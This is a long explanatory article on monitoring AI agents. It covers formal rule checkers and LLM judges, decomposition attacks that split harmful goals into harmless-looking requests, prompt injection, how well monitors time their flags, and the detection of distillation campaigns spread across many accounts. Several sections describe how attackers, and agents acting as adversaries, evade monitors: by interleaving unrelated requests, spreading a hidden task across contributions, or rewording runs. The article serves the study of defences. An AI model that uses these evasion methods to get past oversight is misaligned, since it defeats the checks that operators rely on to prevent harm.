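Each method's score was its F1 over 40 runs. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of a method's findings that are correct. TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even small models working as TRAC's labellers scored higher than the largest models judging on their own, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run.

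Giving the judges the true propositions did not reliably improve their scores. This suggests that the judges recognised individual events well enough but made mistakes in working out whether their order broke a rule.

The scoring favours TRAC to some extent, because TRAC itself produced the correct answers from labels that ordinary code had extracted from the simulation. TRAC could lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge could also lose points by reading an English rule differently from the formula. For example, TRAC restarts a rule after each final verdict, but the judges' instructions leave this out.

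The labels were good in two environments. In ScienceWorld, all six labelling models were 98% or 99% accurate. In TextWorld, five of them were equally accurate, and the smallest, Qwen-7B, reached 87%. In IPC-Trucks, however, every model was between 77% and 79% accurate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was only one percentage point better than Qwen-7B. This may be because some of the propositions, such as whether an area of the truck is free, depend on earlier loading and unloading, which even a larger model can't infer from a single action. TRAC still beat the judges there, which shows how poorly the judges did on 27 rules at once.

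### Longer logs and more rules

To find out what makes order hard to judge, Alamdari and colleagues wrote artificial logs of random events, with lines such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". In a realistic log, a model could guess the order of some events because, for example, a payment usually follows an invoice. Random events prevent such guesses and are very easy to label. Each model had to decide whether a complete log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

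The simple rule required event A to happen and event B to follow at some later step, ◇(*A* ∧ ○◇*B*). The complex rule was a tree of alternatives. After a given event, either of two others had to follow, then either of two more, and so on through four levels.

The gap between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models' accuracy began to drop at a gap of about 10 steps and fell almost to chance, while the strongest models remained accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models also got worse as the gap grew, and the smaller models' accuracy fell to chance.

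Each model judged between 1 and 20 rules on the same log. Accuracy fell as the number of rules grew. This happened with smaller models even on simple rules, and with the strongest models on complex rules.

**The amount of detail at each step.** Each step described several objects, but only one or two mattered. Again, the strongest models lost accuracy only on the complex rule.

Rewording the rules didn't reliably help. Alamdari and colleagues tried seven kinds of rule in casual English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added.

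In the gap test, a larger gap also made the log longer, so the results don't show whether the models had trouble connecting distant events or trouble with long logs. This makes little difference to a company deciding how to audit a long agent run, since real logs are long and have related events that are far apart.

A more serious limitation is that the models had to answer without tools. A model that can write and run a short program could check "B after A" over a million steps without error, which is roughly what TRAC does. Alamdari and colleagues suggest this for future work. The models they list also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle longer logs and more complicated rules.

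Two other comparisons used newer models. *ReguSim* (2026) tested monitors that look for breaches of financial rules by trading agents. A detector made of fixed rules scored 18.5 points of F1 above DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 1.2 points above GPT-5.4 Mini, a difference well within the margin of error. So the advantage of fixed rules depends a good deal on which language model they are compared with. A simple statistical model beat GPT-5.4 Mini by 7.6 points. On average, GPT-5.4 Mini found 80% of the breaches, but only 57% of its flags were correct.

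*AgentLTL* (2026) compared a formal check with a language-model judge on 1,917 agent runs. Both had to decide whether the agent's answer was grounded in the results its tools had returned. They agreed in 77.6% of cases, which sounds respectable. But the formal check passed only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so two checkers giving verdicts at random at those rates would agree about 75.4% of the time:

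0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754.

Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. *AgentLTL* interprets the judge as treating the formal check as necessary but not sufficient, but the overall figures don't fit this well. If the judge had passed only answers that also passed the formal check, the two would have agreed in 85.5% of cases. The actual agreement rate implies that more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the formal check. A company therefore couldn't replace one with the other and expect similar results, though these numbers don't show which was right.

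### Predicting a breach before it happens

For a rule such as "no shipping until payment", a monitor can block the shipping order. Other breaches are harder to prevent at the last moment. Once the agent has taken the knife and spent three steps on something else, it has only one step left to comply. Alamdari and colleagues therefore built a version of TRAC that looks three steps ahead.

Before each step, it asks the agent's model for several possible versions of the next few actions and checks each version against the rules. If, say, four out of ten versions break a rule, the estimated risk is 40%. When the risk passes a threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

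- **Resampling.** The monitor generates five possible actions and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminding.** It adds what remains of the endangered rule to the prompt, in plain English, and tells the agent to double-check.
- **Switching.** It takes the next action from a second copy of the model, whose only instruction is to follow the rules and which knows nothing of the task.

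The tests used simpler tasks than the audits, such as delivering 5 packages instead of 20, again with 40 runs for each method. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the interventions reduced the rate of violations, although the size of the reduction varied. The agents' task performance did not fall significantly. However, a company wouldn't know in advance which intervention would work for its own agent. Alamdari and colleagues also deliberately avoided models so strong that violations were rare, so the benefit for a stronger agent could be smaller.

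Prediction also takes much more computation than checking. With *m* imagined futures of three steps each, the agent's model must generate 3*m* extra actions for every real step, and the monitor must label them all. The imagined futures leave out the environment's responses, so they show what the agent would do next if it received no new information. That is a reasonable guide for a cooking game, but a worse one for an agent whose next step depends on what a customer says.

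### Wrong labels and vague rules

A single wrong label can do lasting damage. If the labeller overlooks a payment, TRAC raises a false alarm when the goods go out, and somebody can correct it. If the labeller reports a payment that never happened, the shipping rule becomes "true" and stays that way, so the agent can ship unpaid goods without a flag. Suppose a labeller wrongly reports *paid* at 1% of steps, and its errors are independent. After 100 steps without a payment, the chance that the monitor has already marked the order as paid is

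1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Labels that are 99% accurate could therefore be too inaccurate for a long run. As with false alarms, the true figure could be much lower if the errors cluster. Where possible, it is safer to take *paid* from the payment system's records and use a language model only for propositions that no database contains.

Other rules are hard to state formally. A labeller can judge whether a greeting was warm, and LTL can then check that the greeting came first, but the logic doesn't make that judgement any more reliable. "Give customers a reasonable time to reply before closing a complaint" doesn't specify how long is reasonable, so somebody has to choose a number of days before writing the formula. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that such choices affect whose interests the monitor protects, and that a precise formula can give the false impression that it captures a social concept.

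Language models can help with the translation. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to translate English plans into formal models and the behaviour expected of them into LTL formulas. A program then checked the models against the formulas. On a simplified test set, the method distinguished valid plans from invalid ones with an F1 score of 96.3%. GPT-5's output was almost always correct in form, but a well-formed formula can still express the wrong rule, as in the case of the two invoices and one payment, and even a perfect monitor will then enforce that wrong rule. Alamdari and colleagues avoided this risk in two of their environments by translating the rules by hand.

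### Rules about many runs

Some rules can't be checked from a single run, even a perfectly labelled one, because they are about sets of runs. Clarkson and Schneider call these rules hyperproperties in their 2009 paper of that name. One of their examples is that a system's average response time over all its runs must be below one second.

Consider a run with two responses that took three seconds each. If the system's other runs contain ten responses of half a second, the average is 11/12 of a second and the system complies. If those ten responses were slow enough, the system would be in breach, so the run alone doesn't show whether the system complies. A larger sample doesn't show this either, because enough fast runs in future could always bring the average down. The rule is thus the equivalent of a liveness property for sets of runs.

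As with the invoice, a company can replace the rule with one it can check. Clarkson and Schneider mention capping the response time in each run, which gives an ordinary safety property. But with a cap of one second, a system that is occasionally slow would fail even if its average were excellent. The company could also limit the average for each calendar month. The set of runs is then complete at the end of the month, and a program can calculate the average.

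Some rules about many runs can be broken in a way that nothing later can undo. Suppose a system stores a secret in *k* shares, and anyone who holds all *k* can rebuild it. The system may reveal some of the shares but must never reveal them all, even in separate runs. Once its runs have together revealed every share, the breach is permanent. Clarkson and Schneider call this a *k*-safety property, because at most *k* runs are enough to prove a breach. They show that checking such a rule is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on *k* copies of the system side by side. A monitor can check the rule about shares by keeping only a list of those already revealed, provided it sees every run.

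TRAC can't express comparisons between separate runs, because it uses ordinary LTL. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) points out that standard LTL refers to only one run at a time, and extends it with phrases such as "for every run" and "there is a run" so that a single formula can compare several runs.

A better language for writing rules doesn't help when checking a rule requires runs that the log doesn't contain. One example is the rule that an assistant's answers to one customer must not depend on another customer's confidential file. The log shows what the assistant answered with the original file, but not what it would have answered with a different one. A tester has to change the file, ask the same question again and compare the answers. As with equal treatment of applicants, one difference proves little, so the tester has to compare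 many answers from each version.

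## What happens when a task is split into harmless-looking steps?

A monitor can enforce a daily transfer limit by adding up amounts, and the shipping rule by looking for a payment. It can't enforce a rule such as "do not help anyone commit fraud" this way, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of steps that amounts to fraud. The monitor has to judge what the steps are for, and splitting the task makes that difficult.

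Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a split task as a series of requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ and a forbidden goal *h* such that

{*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ} ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*,

where ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". In one of their fictional examples, an agent works through a list of office chores and ends up tricking a company's employees out of their passwords and sending its financial data to an outsider. No single request asks for all of that.

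Splitting works on AI models because they tend to judge each request on its own. In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful agent tasks fell from 50% to 10% when the tasks were split into steps. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) shows that monitors reading each step alone have the same weakness when an attacker distributes a backdoor (hidden malicious behaviour) across a team of agents. A monitor can read all the steps together when they are in one conversation, but this is much harder when an attacker spreads them over many accounts.

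### Why ordinary work looks the same

People split innocent tasks too. An office manager might ask an agent to draft a notice to staff, set up a mailbox for replies, send the notice and save the answers in a spreadsheet. The fictional fraud begins similarly. Splitting a task is therefore no evidence against the user, and the innocent and harmful versions may look alike until late in the run.

This makes false alarms the central difficulty. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *p* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are genuine is

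*rb* / (*rb* + *p*(1 − *b*)).

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model judge on coding agents that sometimes went beyond their instructions. The judge caught 95.4% of the runs in which an agent did so and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. If agents went beyond their instructions in 8.1% of runs, about 60% of the judge's flags would be correct. If they did so in only one run in 1,000, less than 2% would be correct.

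False alarms are common even on test data, where harmful runs are usually much more frequent than in real traffic. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four monitor-dataset pairings. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs. The monitors' own scores didn't separate these from the genuine alarms, so a higher threshold would have removed genuine alarms along with false ones.

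Yan and colleagues instead trained a second model to put likely false alarms at the front of the reviewers' queue. When reviewers could check only 5% of the alarms, this method found a third more false alarms than the best existing method in the study. That could save reviewers time, but the monitor would still flag just as many innocent runs.

### Rereading the conversation at every step

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking parts. On average, the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time.

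Each time a new request arrives, their monitor rereads all the user's requests and estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. If the estimate passes a threshold, it halts the conversation. With a carefully written prompt, a small language model stopped 93% of the attacks. It did better than Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

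Chen and colleagues call the defence "surprisingly easy", but their scoring is lenient about timing. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor gets full credit for any flag up to the step at which the goal becomes achievable, even if it halts a harmful conversation at the first request.

An attacker can also put unrelated requests between the steps. In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, which used 50 tasks, this drastically reduced the accuracy of off-the-shelf models acting as monitors. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their monitor stayed robust even with large numbers of random tasks inserted. When Pramod and colleagues inserted an innocent request into each gap with a probability of one half, recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points on their main monitor model. Better prompts or better models could explain why these monitors held up better than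 the earlier ones, but no experiment has separated the two explanations.

### How much the history helps

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 records of agents at work. They took 582 harmful and 583 innocent tasks from DecomposedHarm and had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, write the agent's messages and its tool results. Other records add unrelated requests, show the agent refusing, or involve prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent inside an e-mail or another tool result.

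The records are therefore synthetic. Gemma was also given the harmful goal before writing them, so it may have left clues that a real agent wouldn't. To check this, Pramod and colleagues had it rewrite 50 harmful runs without giving it the goal, and one monitor's results hardly changed. This rules out the most obvious leak, but there may be others.

Each of the 17 monitor configurations gave suspicion scores as a run progressed. One summary of these scores is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher top score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

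Gemma 4, used as the monitor, had an AUC of 0.90 when it read only the AI's current message and 0.96 when it read everything so far. The gap was wider when the monitor could flag at most 10% of innocent runs, with recall of 78% for the current message alone and 96% for the full history. All nine monitor models tested both ways had a higher AUC with the full history.

A step in a split task can still be harmful in itself, since the definition only requires that no single step achieves the final goal. This helps explain why the narrower monitor did so well. In 636 of the 1,059 harmful runs for which Pramod and colleagues could mark the onset of harm, the agent did something concretely harmful before it turned to the final goal. A more careful attacker might leave fewer such steps, which would probably increase the advantage of reading the history.

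### The harm window

A good recall figure doesn't show whether the monitor flagged the run at a useful moment. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark three points in each harmful run:

- *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action
- *O*, the first message in which it commits to the final goal
- *X*, the first tool call at or after *O*, which normally carries out the goal.

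The harm window runs from *E* to *X*. In the fictional fraud, which has 72 messages, the agent drafts the deceptive e-mail at message 14. At message 25 it commits to sending the e-mail, at message 67 it commits to sending out the stolen data, and at message 68 it sends the data. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. The draft doesn't count because it does no harm unless someone sends it. The median window for a split task is much shorter, at 10 messages.

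If *t* is the position of the monitor's first flag, the aim is to maximise

P(*E* ≤ *t* ≤ *X* | harmful run), while P(any flag | innocent run) ≤ 0.1.

The table gives results for four designs that use Gemma 4. The last column covers prompt injection, where the malicious words come from a tool instead of the user.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Recall | First flag inside the window | AUC on prompt injection |
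|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The AI's action | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Everything so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Everything so far | The AI's current action | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Quotes that another call picked from the run | How suspicious the agent is | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

The best of these designs first flagged inside the window in only half of the harmful runs. With another monitor model, Qwen3.6, the best figure was 54%. These figures are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the same runs they tested on. When they set the threshold on separate innocent runs, the quote-based monitor's first flag came inside the window in 38% of harmful runs, too early in 52% and too late in 2%. It never flagged the other 8%.

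Early flags can be justified. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or looking for someone's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no good reason behind it. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the quote-based monitor's score from 50% to 63%. The window's position is uncertain because a language model chose *E*. A model from another company picked exactly the same message in 27 of 40 runs.

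A flag on the forged document is useful to someone trying to prevent fraud. But a company's security team may draft fake phishing e-mails to train its staff, and the earlier a monitor flags a run, the less evidence a reviewer has to tell such a team from a criminal.

*PASTABench* found a similar tendency with different records. Each of its 1,139 runs contains an early warning sign and a later point at which harm becomes irreversible. The 16 language models tested interrupted between those two points and named the right type of risk in 28% of runs on average. They interrupted too early in 47% and too late in fewer than 1%. Many of the smaller models reacted to alarming words, and their performance largely collapsed when neutral words replaced the alarming ones.

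Monitors can time their flags well when the breach is abrupt. Felicia and colleagues built pairs of coding runs with the same assignment, in which one run departed from it at a known step. Of the departures that their language-model judge detected, it flagged 89% within three steps. A set of 847 text patterns detected 86% of the departures, but flagged only 23% of those within three steps, about the same as choosing a step at random. Most of its flags came before the agent had done anything wrong. Flags are probably harder to time when a task is split, because suspicion builds gradually.

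### Runs in which the AI was about to refuse

In another test, Pramod and colleagues copied each harmful run up to *E* and then had the agent refuse, so the new runs contained the suspicious requests but no harmful action by the agent. With most monitor models, the designs that rate the AI's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, even though their thresholds allowed them to flag at most 10% of ordinary innocent runs.

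The monitor that rates the intent of all the tasks did much worse. It flagged 82% to 99% of the refusals on nine models, and on most of them gave the refusal message itself a score of 8 or 9 out of 10. This makes some sense given its prompt, since an agent that refuses because "this looks like fraud" gives further evidence that the tasks are fraudulent.

Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule. If the rule is "the AI must not help with fraud", the agent has complied and the flag wastes a reviewer's time. But the flag may be correct if the rule is "users must not attempt fraud". A company has to decide which rule it is enforcing before it can count false alarms.

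### Judging words or actions

The prompt-injection column in the table gives the strongest reason to judge actions. Every record in that test contains a malicious instruction, including the innocent records, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that rates the content of the conversation is therefore given much the same instruction either way, and its AUC of 0.52 is hardly better than guessing. A monitor that rates the AI's current action, given the same history, reached 0.99. On split tasks, rating the action instead of the content lowered AUC by less than 0.01.

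*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) found a similar problem in a probe that reads the agent's internal activity. The probe raised an early alarm in all 99 runs in which the agent encountered an attack but stayed safe, and in 18 of 40 runs without an attack. It had learned to recognise attacks, which is weak evidence of what the agent will do next. Monitors predicted the unsafe action better when they were trained to compare agents that gave in with agents that resisted. The training examples therefore need to include agents that saw malicious text and behaved well.

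A monitor that judges the AI's actions warns a company later than one that judges the user's requests, because the request comes before the AI's response. In Pramod and colleagues' records, the delay is often a single message. The monitor that rates the tasks' intent frequently flagged the user's request just before *E*. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the AI's messages, the share of its flags that fell inside the window rose from 17% to 41%. Much of its poor timing therefore came from scoring other messages as well.

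### How much to read, and how often

Rereading the conversation takes more computing as the run grows. If a run has *N* messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once reads *N* in total. A monitor that rereads everything after each message reads

1 + 2 + … + *N* = *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

Pramod and colleagues' harmful runs averaged about 30 messages. Over a run of that length, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every new message reads 465 messages in total, compared with 30 if it reads each message once. A company can cut the total roughly in half by running the monitor only when the AI speaks or acts.

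Using a small model can also save money. On split tasks, both designs that read the full history kept an AUC of at least 0.90 with a 2-billion-parameter model, which supports Chen and colleagues' case for cheap monitors. But on prompt injection, the AUC of the design that judges actions fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest one.

Asking the monitor to reason step by step made it write much more text, with little or no improvement in performance. Pramod and colleagues tried this with four prompts adapted from DecomposedHarm. On Gemma 4, the monitors wrote 49 to 80 times as much text, and AUC rose by between 0.01 and 0.04. On Qwen3.6, they wrote 38 to 113 times as much and did slightly worse.

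A monitor doesn't have to use a language model. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a running score based on text patterns, which flagged 90.8% of 588 attacks and 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them real chats. But those attacks are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and they often contain telltale phrases. Of the 54 attacks that the score missed, 39 contained only weak signals. A well-split task may also contain only weak signals, so this method would probably catch fewer of them.

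A monitor's false-alarm rate can change on new data. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set each detector's threshold to give 90% recall on a test set, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 ordinary conversations. One detector flagged 11.6% of them, and 20% after calibration on a reworded version of the same test set. Other detectors flagged none.

Some companies can't tolerate a false-positive rate near 10%. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit to 2%, five of six combinations of a basic design and a type of attack had no usable threshold on Gemma 4. This happened because the monitors gave some innocent runs the maximum score. If 3% of innocent runs score 10 out of 10, even the strictest threshold that flags anything will flag those 3%. A monitor with a finer scale might avoid these ties, but only if it can tell such runs from harmful ones.

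### Attackers who adapt

Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their records don't show that a monitor can withstand a determined adversary. In a small trial, they let a language model rewrite harmful runs that a monitor had caught, giving it the monitor's reasons and up to five attempts at each run. The model never evaded the monitor in more than 5 of 40 runs while keeping the harm intact. But it could only change the wording around actions the agent had already taken, whereas a real attacker can choose different actions.

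They also describe work in which attackers had that freedom and did much better. In the SLEIGHT-Bench test, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, with its false-positive rate held at 1%, missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten trials. In another experiment, by Hills and colleagues, an agent spread a hidden task over several contributions to a software project. Showing the monitor more of the history didn't stop this, but a monitor that tracked how suspicious details built up across contributions did catch it.

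In these two experiments, the agent itself is the adversary, so they don't measure how often users succeed by splitting tasks. They do suggest that access to the full history is not enough. A monitor may also need to record which earlier details could matter later and connect them to new ones as they appear.

### When to interrupt

Most of these monitors can only flag a run or leave it alone. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained one that can also pause and ask a question. It chooses before each action whether the agent should continue, ask or stop, and its reward in training depends on how close the agent is to causing harm:

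| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, but no breach yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The action that breaks the rule, with time left to prevent harm | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the breach, with harm still preventable | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The monitor also learned from its false alarms. After several similar ones, it wrote a rule describing when such cases are harmless. Gu and colleagues kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms they tried it on and none of the similar real violations. Training on violations alone had made the monitor flag more safe runs. Adding feedback from false alarms raised the share of safe runs left alone from 77% to 80%, but lowered the share of unsafe runs interrupted at least two actions before the harm from 21.5% to 19.5%.

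The errors are still large. The smaller version failed to step in by the last useful moment in 27.6% of unsafe runs and interrupted 20% of safe ones. The larger version failed in 21.7% of unsafe runs and interrupted 25.2% of safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5, with only a prompt, failed about as often and interrupted 11.5% of safe runs. Two older monitors failed in fewer than 10% of unsafe runs but interrupted more than half of the safe ones.

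All these tests used recorded runs, so they don't show how people respond to the questions. A user can clear up a misunderstanding in a sentence but can also lie, so asking is most useful when the monitor can check the reply, for example by looking up whether the security team has approved a training exercise.

The best moment to interrupt also depends on whether the next action can be undone. An agent can delete a draft, but it can't recall stolen data. A company could let a mildly suspicious run continue but hold back e-mails, payments and deletions until a reviewer has checked the run. In the fictional fraud, the agent could still write its draft at message 14, but the e-mails to employees would have to wait. Innocent users would face delays only when a run reached one of the restricted actions. As with the shipping rule, the monitor must recognise every tool that can carry out those actions,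 including a general-purpose command line.

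## Can misuse spread over many accounts be detected?

Providers have detected some misuse of this kind. In mid-September 2025, for example, Anthropic found an operation in which attackers split their work with Claude Code into harmless-looking tasks. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The overall plan stayed in the group's own software, where Claude couldn't see it, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms.

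The amount of activity exposed the group. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, faster than any human team could. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. They confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, so detection came too late for some targets.

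Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor that does it covertly with Claude breaks Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach.

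The wording of the requests was also little evidence of misuse. One prompt, similar to those the laboratories used, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any company that analyses data might ask for that. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

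### What linked the accounts

Much of the evidence came from outside the conversations. Anthropic used request metadata (the information that accompanies a request's wording) in all three investigations, together with network addresses and signs of shared infrastructure.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
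| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Some of these clues, such as a shared payment method, show that accounts belong together but not who runs them. Others, such as a match with a staff profile, can identify the owner of a single account. A provider can stop a campaign knowing only that the accounts are connected, but it has to know who runs them before it can publicly accuse a company.

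Showing that two accounts share an operator doesn't always reveal whether they serve the same purpose. The laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

A provider also sees only its own traffic, so an actor who divides a project between two providers leaves each with only part of the evidence. In some cases, Anthropic relied on other companies that had observed the same actors on their platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar operation, which began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected internal reasoning, which users don't normally see.

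These campaigns have continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, lists distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short digest of a trade-press article, reports 151 million exchanges in one campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. That would be about nine times the total for the three laboratories in February.

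A provider caught each of these cases, so they can't show how much coordinated misuse goes unnoticed. They probably also overrepresent careless actors, because a group that paid for each account separately and varied its timing would have been harder to find.

### What the 90% reduction measures

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is the same estimate, because a cut of 90 to 99% leaves between a tenth and a hundredth of the original amount.

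The figure isn't a recall rate for linked accounts. 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence:

- **Restricted access to reasoning.** Customers with API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the history of a conversation with the newest models, which closes one route to the hidden reasoning.
- **A two-stage classifier.** It blocks attempts to extract the reasoning and has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.
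- **A price for persistence.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

None of these layers requires Anthropic to know which accounts belong together. The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, and linking accounts may have helped with those bans. The overall reduction combines the effects of all these measures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much linking accounts contributed.

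The defences cost Anthropic revenue on trillions of tokens, because the distillers it turned away were paying customers. A blocked distiller can also move to another company's less protected model and continue copying there.

A competitor might still benefit from collecting much less. 许 reports that in Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, and one trained only on summaries of that reasoning still scored 71.8%. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a defence is likely to fail if it lets a copier reconstruct even approximate reasoning, because further training can make up much of the difference.

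### Why a monitor can't compare everything with everything

The most thorough way to look for coordinated sessions would be to compare each one with every other. The number of pairs among *N* sessions is

*N*(*N* − 1)/2,

so one million sessions form about 500 billion pairs. If a language model could compare a pair for a hundredth of a cent, the comparison would cost $50 million, and twice as many sessions would cost four times as much. Pairs may not be enough, either. In the example of the three $400 transfers, any two of them stay within the $1,000 limit. One million sessions form about 170 quadrillion groups of three.

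Cheaper computing would reduce the cost but not the number of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the million sessions are harmful. A monitor that judges sessions one at a time, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would flag 80 harmful sessions and 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 42 working weeks to check them all. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%.

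Comparing sessions in pairs makes the problem worse. If all 100 harmful sessions belong to one campaign, they form 4,950 pairs, or about one in every 100 million pairs of sessions. A test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would still produce about 500,000 false links.

This explains why a provider needs several kinds of evidence. By Bayes' rule, if two clues are independent,

odds after both clues = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂,

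where *L* is how many times more likely a clue is for two accounts in the same campaign than for two unrelated accounts. Take a shared payment card, and suppose that 10% of the campaign's pairs share one, compared with one in a million unrelated pairs. Then *L* is 100,000, which sounds conclusive. But the odds started at about 1 to 100 million, so after this clue they are still about 1,000 to 1 against. Among 500 billion pairs, there would be about 500,000 innocent pairs with a shared card, such as relatives or colleagues, and about 500 from the campaign. A second clue, such as synchronised traffic, with an *L* of 10,000 would bring the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour.

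However, the clues are often not independent. Colleagues may share a payment card, a network address and working hours because they work in the same office. Multiplying the three ratios would then make an ordinary company look like a group coordinating misuse.

Once investigators have confirmed one harmful account, they can do better than these figures suggest. They can look for other accounts that share its payment card or infrastructure, which takes at most one comparison per remaining account. This works only if the provider still has the relevant records and the attacker's accounts have something in common.

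### Clustering requests as they arrive

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for connections across accounts while requests are still coming in, because a ten-day investigation would finish too late to stop an attack that takes an afternoon. In a separate test, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack split within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts.

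Their monitor takes each new request through five steps:

1. **Score it.** A language model reads the request with its conversation so far and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. **Convert it to a vector.** Another model turns the text into a list of *d* numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Assign it to a cluster.** The monitor compares the new vector with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
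4. **Accumulate the evidence.** Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests, sorted by score and without duplicates.
5. **Escalate rarely.** In a few cases, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones from related clusters, including those from other accounts, and decides whether to refuse it.

To find the nearest cluster, the monitor multiplies the new vector *e* by each cluster's centre *c*ⱼ, number by number, and adds up the products. The cluster with the highest total is the nearest. When requests keep matching the same two clusters, the monitor merges those clusters.

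A new request can trigger the last step in two ways. It may be suspicious in itself, though not enough for an outright refusal, or its cluster may have gathered enough weak evidence. In the second case, the *k* highest scores in the cluster must add up to more than a set threshold, and each must exceed a minimum. For example, if *k* is 5 and the threshold is 2, five requests that score 0.45 each would trigger a review, although the monitor might have ignored any one of them.

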